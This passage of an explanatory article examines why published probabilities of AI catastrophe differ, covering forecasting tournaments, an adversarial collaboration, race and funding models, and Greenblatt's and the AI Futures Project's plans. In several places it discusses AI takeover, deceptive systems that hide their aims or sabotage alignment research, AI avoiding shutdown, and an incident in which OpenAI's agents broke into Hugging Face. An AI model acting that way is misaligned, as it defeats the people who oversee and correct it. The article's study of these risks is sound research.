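| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |

Lifland gave Metaculus' AI forecasts little weight. He thought the site rewarded people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also lets anyone take part, while Samotsvety chose its members. But Lifland acknowledged that recruiting some of them through social connections had tilted the group towards effective altruism.

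Shallow forecasting can't be the whole explanation, because some people who study the risk at length still put it very low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters gave 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much after working together.

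The difference in outcomes probably matters more. Applying Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover to Samotsvety's forecasts gives an extinction risk of about 6% for the whole group and 3.5% for the five forecasters less involved in effective altruism. The second figure is close to what Metaculus forecasts implied in April 2022. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt allows centuries for extinction to follow, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement came from forecasting different outcomes.

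### Proposals for better questions

Reciprocal scoring is one way to reward forecasts about distant or fatal events. Forecasters earn more for correctly predicting another group's answers, so they can get their reward within months, but two groups that share a mistake will both score well. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the method's use for long-run questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

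Forecasters may even be predicting how the answer format affects survey responses. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a 2025 forum post, cites a survey in which people put human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

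Another proposal is a resolution council, a panel that agrees in advance to give its best judgement on questions with no objective answer. A council would make resolution less dependent on one person's retweets, and it could decide whether alignment was good enough without waiting for proof. Its verdict would still depend on who chose the members, since a council of Yudkowsky's colleagues and one of AI company executives might never agree on what evidence was sufficient.

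Metaculus has a question on what percentage of alignment experts in a 2029 survey will consider the techniques of that time sufficient. The median forecast fell from 40.6% in September 2025 to 19.8% in June 2026. The number of forecasters rose only from 35 to 37, so most of the fall probably came from people revising their answers. These figures are predicted shares of experts, not probabilities that the techniques will be sufficient.

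Rohin Shah proposed a more demanding test in *Competition*, a contest to improve on his forecast of when most AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. He imagined interviewing every top AI researcher each year. He would count how many of those working on AGI understood the main concerns and thought at least one had to be solved before anyone built superintelligence. The yearly interviews could also show when researchers who once had such a concern began to think it was solved.

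By April 2025, sixteen traders had bet on Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI is reached?* They gave a 67% chance that the median would be above 10% and a 25% chance that it would be above 20%. AGI here means an AI that does AI research better than the average researcher working without an AI. The traders therefore expected researchers to remain considerably worried even after such a system existed.

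Individual researchers can set up narrower questions by promising to judge a particular line of alignment work in, say, four years, and opening a market on their verdict. The market price could help someone decide which line of research to join now, though it wouldn't give the odds of solving alignment.

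## Why the estimates run from near zero to near certainty

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe run from below 0.01% to nearly 100%. Some of this spread arises because people are estimating different events. But in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a concerned group and a sceptical group who answered the same question and still ended at 20% and 0.12%, so a large part of the disagreement must be real.

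*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disagreements into those about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Disagreements about definitions are the easiest to deal with, and a different definition can greatly change an estimate without anyone changing their mind.

### How far the question moves the answer

Take an invented forecaster who holds these beliefs:

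- Superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100.
- When it arrives, there is a 5% chance that researchers have a complete solution to alignment, and a 60% chance that their methods are at least good enough to prevent a takeover.
- If the methods aren't good enough, AI takes over half the time.
- If AI takes over, there is a 25% chance that everyone dies.

Assume also that any takeover or extinction follows soon after superintelligence arrives, and that good enough methods always work. The forecaster could then truthfully give any of these answers:

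| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will researchers have a complete solution when superintelligence arrives? | 5% |
| Will their methods be good enough when it arrives? | 60% |
| If it arrives, will humanity avoid an AI takeover? | 80% |
| Will humanity avoid an AI takeover before 2100? | 82% |
| Will humanity avoid an AI takeover before 2050? | 90% |
| Will humanity avoid extinction by AI before 2050? | 97.5% |

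A journalist could fairly describe this person as almost sure that alignment will fail, or as almost sure that humanity will survive.

Real forecasters also change their estimates when the condition changes, though by less. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI, but raised it to 1% when the organisers told them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. The tournament's domain experts had given about 3% without that assumption, so doubts about whether AGI will arrive in time explain only part of the gap between the groups.

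### One critical try or many

A central technical dispute among people estimating the probability of the same event is whether developers can learn from their failures. Yudkowsky argues that somebody will eventually run a dangerously intelligent AI for the first time, and that alignment has to work on that first try.

Estimates can differ widely depending on whether people could recover from a failed attempt at alignment. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of working. If the first failure is fatal, the overall chance of success is also 50%. If people have a 90% chance of recovering from each failure and trying again, the overall chance rises to about 91%, even though each attempt is no more likely to work.

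In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team commented on Yudkowsky's list of more than 40 arguments. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* shows them repeatedly accepting a claim while doubting that it made disaster likely:

| Yudkowsky's claim | Typical response | Why at least one member gave it less weight |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with unintended aims could easily take over | Agree | It depends on how closely people monitor the system |
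| Alignment must work on the first critical try | Mostly agree | Developers can hold back a system's abilities until alignment works |
| Some problems appear only in dangerous settings | Mostly agree | Researchers can create similar problems in safe settings first |
| Discovering that a model plans to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger model that doesn't | Mostly agree | The discovery would transform the debate about AI risk |

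The members concluded that they should have given each argument two scores, one for whether it was true and one for how much it added to the risk. Any survey that asks experts whether they find an argument for AI risk valid has the same problem. Only eight people gave their views, anonymously and before today's models existed, but their answers show how two researchers can accept nearly the same premises and reach very different probabilities.

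Since then, researchers have built many of the safe examples that the team hoped for. These "model organisms" are models deliberately given some form of misalignment to see which remedies work. Transformer quotes Hubinger as saying that they provide "a testing ground for iteration". This helps with faults people can see, but several DeepMind members agreed that nobody can rely on behaviour alone to judge a highly intelligent, deceptive AI. If such a system passes every test, developers will have no visible fault to correct until it misbehaves.

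**Does success with today's models carry over?** In 2019, Bengio, Russell and LeCun were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values, but that worry has faded. The leading method then was trial and error in simulated worlds, as when AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Language models instead learn a good deal about human values from human writing. But as Thorstad points out, understanding moral values is different from being motivated by them, and whether AI will be so motivated remains an open question.

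Yudkowsky also argues that alignment training done in safe conditions would have to keep working in very different, dangerous ones. A DeepMind member asked why developers couldn't train for the dangerous conditions directly. But a mistake during that training might itself be disastrous. Another member doubted that greater intelligence would change conditions so abruptly.

**Can AI do the alignment research?** Yudkowsky claims that no AI output that humans can check would be powerful enough to save the world. Members of the DeepMind team disagreed, one of them arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of many mathematical proofs, but less clearly so of a research plan whose flaws might show up only in a superintelligence.

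The order in which AI develops abilities also matters. If it becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes good at deception, people can get a lot of help from it while they can still trust it. If it becomes good at deception first, it might sabotage the research. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for supervising stronger AI had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

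### Who the experts are

Field wanted to know why AI experts disagree about risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He reached most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

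The survey's respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements, so the results are not probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. The respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it misbehaved, while the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

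Many respondents barely knew the ideas behind the alignment debate. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

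Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. His data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

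He ran a more direct test by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of what months of study would do, but the result gives no sign that explaining the concepts would close the gap.

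### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity. They could earn money by persuading other participants and by predicting other people's forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause. The superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most over AI.

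Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Part of the gap therefore seems to reflect how fragile people think the world is, rather than their views on alignment.

Recruitment probably contributed as well. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The category of "expert" was also broad. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said he met nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

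Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The paper points out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern fits the explanation, but it is also what one would expect from people who think dangerous AI is still some way off.

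Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a 2025 follow-up, covers 38 of the 172 questions and shows that both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

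That is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI, but a much weaker reason to reject their view of the danger. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

The format of the question could matter more than any of this. When the institute tested members of the public, their extinction estimates were 750,000 times lower if they gave odds instead of percentages. The test offered examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, and these alone may have lowered the answers.

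An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a thousandfold effect on superforecasters would transform the results. The test didn't include either group, so nobody knows how much asking for percentages affected the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

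### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

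For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought | 90% | 88% |
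| Within 1,000 years, AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused even these small changes.

They searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, and looked mainly for ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. A 1% chance of a 0.9-point rise is an expected change of only 0.009 percentage points, so the sceptics did not expect the answer to change their estimate much.

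One of the top cruxes was whether METR would find that AI had these abilities. Learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants by about 1.2 points on average. A finding that AI had them would worry both groups more, so much of the expected narrowing presumably comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if METR finds nothing.

The groups would also have changed their minds over different evidence. For the concerned participants, the most influential questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, although a long war between major powers would also have changed their estimates. The sceptics would have been moved by lethal new technologies, or by real AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. This suggests that the dispute over first tries and repeated correction does more to explain why worried researchers differ from one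 another than why sceptics aren't worried. A sceptic who already puts the danger near 0.1% can't lower that estimate much after a breakthrough in alignment.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The groups almost agreed on whether AI would outperform humans at most intellectual work this century, but their estimates of when AI would take over as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

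Estimates that had differed more than 150-fold narrowed to 30% and 40% when the question covered 1,000 years and a wider range of harms. Both changes happened together, so we can't tell which one narrowed the gap more.

These differences came from two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of how many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, perhaps because anyone predicting something unprecedented has little else to rely on.

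The groups' failure to converge is moderate evidence that they didn't disagree simply because they hadn't heard or understood each other. The institute judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but one forum reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out an important argument. This was the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

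The result is weaker evidence about whether argument can persuade anyone. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and somebody without a settled view might have reacted differently. Other adversarial collaborations have also ended without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2026 survey of 29 scholars from 13 completed projects in various fields, reports that about 34% described some change in beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in those projects could often test their theories by running a study together, which is not possible for predictions about 2100.

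The institute's work later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025). It would be useful to question the same 22 people again, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, to see whether real incidents change sceptics' minds as much as they said they would.

### Whether to average the numbers

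Averaging forecasts has a good record on questions that events can settle, because people make different mistakes and some of these cancel out. The institute found that the median of the tournament participants' forecasts on the 38 resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But the median did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

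Averaging forecasts only makes sense when they are about the same event. Averaging one person's 10% for extinction within a decade with another's 22% for a takeover at any time gives 16%, which is not the probability of any specific event.

Even when forecasters answer the same question, the result can depend on how their answers are combined. The ordinary average of the two groups' final medians in the collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Samotsvety used, gives about 1.7%. The ordinary average is right for someone who thinks each group's figure is equally likely to be the correct one to use. The geometric mean suits someone who treats the two figures as imprecise readings of the same quantity, with errors that multiply the true value up or down. Nobody has enough resolved forecasts of existential risk to check which description is better.

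The result also depends on who is recruited. If the institute had recruited 16 sceptics and six concerned participants, with the same views as the actual members of each group, the ordinary average would have been 5.5%. When many forecasters have learned the same arguments from the same community, they are likely to make similar mistakes, so adding more of them does little to cancel those mistakes out.

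Alexander faced this problem in practice after the tournament, because his own estimate of extinction from AI was 33%, far above either group's. He saw good reason to defer to experts and proven forecasters, as he would want a vaccine sceptic to do, but he found some of the arguments for a low risk weak. He compromised by lowering his estimate to 20–25%. He also noted, half-jokingly, that the experts and superforecasters had been just as unwilling to defer to each other.

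A government or funder can sometimes avoid choosing an average by testing a decision against both groups' figures. If a safety measure is worth its cost at 0.12% as well as at 20%, they can decide without settling the dispute. If it is worth the cost only at 20%, an average of 10% or 1.7% would hide that the decision depends on which group is right.

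## How the odds depend on research time and political will

Forecasters who agree about how hard alignment is can still disagree about the odds if they expect powerful AI at different dates. The simplest way to include the deadline is to treat alignment research and AI development as a race. T_research is the number of years until researchers have a good enough method, T_AI is the number of years until somebody builds AGI, and:

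P(success) = P(T_research < T_AI)

Nobody knows how long AGI or alignment will take, so a forecaster has to spread probability over many possible dates. The easiest assumption is that each event has a fixed chance of happening in any year, however long people have already waited. Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time. If AGI takes an average of A years, alignment takes an average of R years, and neither affects the other, the chance that alignment comes first is A / (A + R).

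Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment takes 20 years on average and AGI takes eight. The chance of solving alignment before AGI arrives is then 8/28, or about 29%. Researchers can still succeed because alignment may take less time than average, or AGI may take more.

Doubling the speed of research cuts the average time needed to solve alignment to ten years and raises the chance of success to 8/18, or about 44%. Delaying AGI by five years has almost the same effect. Researchers have a 22% chance of finishing during the extra five years, and if they don't, their chance of finishing before AGI is still 28.6%, so the total is 0.221 + 0.779 × 0.286 = 0.444. This holds only if AGI cannot arrive during those five years. A policy that only raised the average wait for AGI from eight years to 13 would give a 39% chance.

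The assumption of a fixed yearly chance doesn't fit research well, because each year's work builds on the last. The right-hand column shows the opposite extreme, in which alignment needs exactly 20 years of work at the present speed and only the date of AGI is uncertain.

| | Alignment takes 20 years on average | Alignment takes exactly 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29% | 8% |
| Research goes twice as fast | 44% | 29% |
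| AGI arrives five years later | 44% | 15% |

So two forecasters with the same averages can disagree about the odds, and about whether faster research or a delay would help more.

### What the race leaves out

Even if researchers find an alignment method in time, a developer might ignore it. If that happens in a sixth of the cases where the method exists, the chance of success falls from 29% to 24%.

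Alignment may also be impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes views that range from alignment being a problem about the size of the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, to its being impossible. Someone who gives a 20% chance that alignment is impossible can't put success above 80%, however long the delay.

The timing of a delay matters too. If Leike is right that current models are the easy case, some of the work can't start until stronger models exist, and five years with those models would help more than five years without them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends, in many cases, moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

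AI may speed up both alignment research and AI development. If it makes both ten times faster, their average times fall to two years and 0.8 years, but the chance of success stays at 29% because it depends only on the ratio of the two averages. If AI development becomes ten times faster but alignment research only five times faster, the chance drops to 17%.

A delay becomes much more valuable in the first of those cases. Five extra years of research at ten times the speed would raise the chance of success from 29% to 94%. This assumes that AI systems do good alignment research throughout the delay and that nobody uses them to build something more dangerous. The most ambitious proposals for slowing AI depend on much the same assumptions.

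### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) links the risk of AI takeover to political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. More political will gives a developer or government more lead time, which is the time it can spend on safety before a rival catches up. Several of the plans end in a "handoff", in which people hand the work to AI systems.

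| Plan | Who supplies the political will | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Spend ten years on extensive safety work while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | Secure one to three years of lead time for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Use its lead of two to nine months on alignment, then make a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
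| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from its leaders | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of the AI and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to build more political will |

He estimates a 7% risk of takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. This gap is far larger than most disputes about a single alignment method could produce, and both estimates reflect one person's view of how hard the problem is.

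The extra years can't explain the whole gap. In the invented race with 20 years of research, a ten-year delay would still leave a 43% chance that researchers finish too late. Greenblatt's Plan A also includes heavy investment in safety, and some alignment failures don't lead to a takeover. His two figures therefore combine the effects of time, money and caution, so a reader can't work out from them how much one extra year would help.

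Plan E, the scenario in which hardly anyone is trying to prevent takeover, still has an estimated one-in-four chance of avoiding it. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* similarly gives the world a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding takeover with essentially no growth in effort on the problem. On these views, political will greatly affects the odds but does not determine the outcome.

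Although Plan A is the safest, Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This makes sense if political will is most likely to be low. Stuart Russell, who thinks safe AI is possible but doesn't expect it without regulation, would presumably put more of the effort into getting governments to act. They disagree partly about how much a well-meaning team can achieve inside a company that is racing its rivals.

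### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes how a plan with a decade of lead time might work. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and publish their research, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, is one of the scenario's six authors, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

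The scenario has its own Plans A to D, and they don't all match Greenblatt's. Its Plan B, for instance, involves sabotaging other countries' AI projects to gain time. It also has a Plan S, which is to shut down AI development altogether.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows the scenario's Plan A. Its authors think Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening in some form. If companies keep racing, Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not. His 15% is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, but "total catastrophe" may cover more than AI takeover, and the two plans differ in detail. Both men think about a decade of careful work would remove most of the danger.

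Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be nearly enough. His interviewer asked why companies couldn't learn from each incident, as OpenAI would from the Hugging Face break-in. He answered that a misaligned system may hide its aims, leaving developers nothing to learn from until it is too late. He also expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to repeat a training run with a different design, which would add to the time needed.

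He adds that safe methods may carry a "safety tax". For example, if a safe design needs ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one, and the supply of computing power grows tenfold in a year or two, developers who can wait that long can use the safe design. A company with only the two to nine months of Greenblatt's Plan C could not wait that long without losing its lead.

Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and those went much better on average. The exercises are better evidence of how people might behave under pressure than of how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned. Even as evidence of behavior they are limited, since the players knew that nothing real was at stake.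 In one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align their successors, and the people playing the chief executives told them to go faster.

In one of the failed games, governments restricted computing power without requiring companies to publish their research. This delayed AGI but also slowed alignment research. Few people could work with the most advanced AI, and AI systems couldn't do this work themselves, so there was little progress in several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice.

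Critics have attacked Plan A from both sides. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi collects many of the responses and considers the loudest objection that superintelligence isn't coming soon. He disagrees, but accepts that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. In the invented race, a delay helps less when AGI is further away. If AGI is 60 years away on average, the chance of success is already 75%, and a five-year delay adds only about six points, compared with 16 when AGI is eight years away.

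In the same collection, Soares objects that Plan A is too weak. He expects people working on alignment with AI systems to settle on wrong answers and continue when they should stop. But he says trying the plan could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down, which he thinks has a chance of working.

### Whether AI can shorten the research

Soares's objection matters because even a decade may be too short for human researchers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that humans working without AI help would probably need longer. He thinks success within a few years is plausible only if they first build AI researchers that are actually aligned, roughly as capable as human experts, and able to work in enormous numbers, such as a billion of them thinking 100 times faster than people.

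In the plan's first stage, developers have AI systems monitor one another while teams of testers try to defeat the safeguards. Developers then use better training data and methods for inspecting a model's internal workings to build expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. Large numbers of these systems do the remaining research, which aims to design AI that people can understand much more thoroughly or even prove safe. If the work fails, the pause can continue.

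The huge workforce matters less than it sounds. If the work could be divided evenly, a billion researchers at 100 times human speed would finish the two million researcher-years in Bensinger's survey in about ten minutes. But Bensinger imagined a team working together for 200 years, and if each step has to wait for the last, 200 years of thought would take two years at that speed. Experiments would slow the work further, since a training run doesn't finish 100 times sooner when researchers think 100 times faster.

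Trusting AI's help with alignment research is a harder problem than using it to speed up the work, because a deceptive system could sabotage the research with a convincing but false solution. Suppose AI help raises the chance that researchers announce a solution in time from 29% to 60%, but a third of the announced solutions are wrong. The chance of real success then rises to 40%, but there is also a 20% chance that developers go ahead because they wrongly believe they are safe. Some of those developers might have waited if they had no solution.

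Kokotajlo bases his case for automated research on what future systems could do and doesn't measure how much time current ones save. He isn't sure that expert-level AI could make enough progress, and he thinks researchers will probably succeed only if governments carry out Plan A really well. Overall, he predicts that people are "not going to solve these problems in time".

### Models that combine preparation with AGI dates

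*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model for funders deciding when to spend. It uses a level of "preparedness" instead of a single finish line. Preparedness rises with research, which covers technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models, and with influence over how developers build AGI, whether through personal contacts or government policy.

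The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the top. The model calculates this chance for each possible year of AGI's arrival and weights it by how likely that year is:

P(success) = sum over all years *t* of P(AGI arrives in *t*) × P(success if AGI arrives in *t*)

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, and that alignment would have a 20% chance of succeeding in 2030 and a 60% chance in 2040, when researchers would be better prepared. The overall chance of success is then 40%. An agreement that delayed AGI until 2040 would raise it to 60%, if research continued as before.

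The model also discounts success in later years, by 2% a year in the standard case, partly because some other catastrophe might come first. With their best guesses for everything else, Cook and Corlouer found that the result depended heavily on how much money funders started with:

| Starting money | Discounted probability of success |
|---|---|
| $400 million | 9% |
| $2 billion | 22% |
| $4 billion, their figure for the existing budget | 32% |
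| $40 billion | 67% |

These percentages come from the S-shaped curve that the two authors chose, so they aren't independent evidence that alignment has a 32% chance of success. A user can define "success" as either avoiding existential catastrophe or aligning AGI with human values, and should choose different settings for each.

The best rate of spending depends on both when AGI arrives and how hard the problem is. If AGI is likely around 2030, the model's best plan is to spend about 35% of the money each year if the problem is hard and about 25% if it is easy. If AGI is likely around 2050, the best rates are roughly 5% a year for a hard problem and 15% for an easy one. A funder with plenty of time and a hard problem can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

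A warning shortly before AGI also helps. If funders get a year's notice and can spend 20% of their money during it, the discounted probability of success is 56% higher than with no warning. With six months' notice and 10% of the money, it is 36% higher. These increases are relative, so a 56% rise would take a 20% chance of success to about 31%. To benefit, funders would need to recognise the warning and have a plan ready.

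Research and influence each get about half of the spending in the main results, but the split depends on how easily one can replace the other. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, because it is cheaper under the model's assumptions. If they are very poor substitutes, funders have to buy influence quickly, since good research achieves little when nobody can make developers use it. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model handles other people's research badly and keeps the rate of diminishing returns constant. The model's inputs are also four years old.

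Bostrom instead assumes that somebody can choose when to launch superintelligence. Each year of waiting lets researchers reduce the risk that it kills everyone, but people die of other causes in the meantime. He counts only people alive today and assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend their average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching at once then gives them a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the risk is below 97%.

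In most cases he finds that waiting some years is better than either. In this simplified version of his model, the risk of catastrophe at launch starts at 50%, and 2.5% of people die each year before launch, which matches an average remaining life of 40 years. The rates of safety progress are invented.

| How much of the remaining launch risk researchers remove each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
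| 10% | 9 years |
| 20% | 7 years |
| 90% | 2 years |

A long pause is unnecessary if alignment research progresses very quickly, but waiting is also pointless if progress is very slow. So pessimism about the research doesn't always support a longer pause, at least for someone who considers only people alive today.

Counting future generations makes a longer wait worthwhile. In an example from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. On those figures, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk is down to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 37 years, compared with nine in the table above. According to the paper, most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals, than about humanity's, and will accept more risk than is best for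 humanity. A company that sets its own launch date is therefore likely to launch too early even if it has no rivals.

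## Why a probability of success does not measure the value of extra work

A funder considering a grant for alignment research needs to know how much the grant would raise the chance of success. If *e* is the total effort, in money or researcher-years, and P(*e*) is the success probability at that effort, then:

Gain from a grant = P(*e* + grant) − P(*e*)

A small grant raises the probability of success by about the size of the grant multiplied by the slope of the curve that relates that probability to funding. Steep and nearly flat curves can both pass through the same published probability, so that probability alone does not determine how much the grant would help.

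One simple family of curves shows how much this matters. It uses the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

P / (1 − P) = (*e* / *e*₀)^*k*

Here *e*₀ is the effort that would give an even chance of success, and *k* is how strongly the odds respond to effort. If *k* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the odds. If *k* is 0.1, doubling the effort raises the odds by only about 7%. A 30% chance means odds of 0.43, so doubling the effort takes the odds to 0.86 if *k* is 1 and to 0.46 if *k* is 0.1.

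| Chance of success now | *k* | Chance after doubling effort | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 46% | 16 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 31.5% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 99.95% | 0.05 |

Doubling the effort gains three times as much in the 5% case as in the 30% case with the lower *k*. So extra work can have a high value when the probability of success is low, and very little value when the probability is fairly high.

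The slope of these curves is *k* × P × (1 − P) / *e*, so it also depends on current spending, *e*. With *k* at 1, an extra $1 million adds about 0.05 percentage points to the probability of success in a field with $100 million in spending and a 5% chance of success, but only 0.02 points in a field with $1 billion in spending and a 30% chance.

Greenblatt's view that risk responds strongly to effort implies that *k* is large. Bensinger's question was about a huge research effort, so the answers don't measure *k* at the present level of spending. Without measurements, people have mostly argued about the shape of the curve from general principles.

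### Yudkowsky's logistic curve

In 2022, Yudkowsky placed humanity near the flat bottom of a logistic curve, which is S-shaped like the curve in Cook and Corlouer's model. He wrote that doubling the chance of survival from there would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He said he had worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, where the curve is steeper.

Yudkowsky suggested that people stop hoping to survive and try to help humanity "die with dignity", which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale the logistic curve becomes a straight line, and any project that doubles the odds earns the same credit, whatever the starting probability. But doubling the odds raises a 50% probability by 17 percentage points and a 1% probability by about one. The scale may help a discouraged researcher choose between alignment projects, but a funder comparing alignment with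 another cause still needs to know the gain in percentage points.

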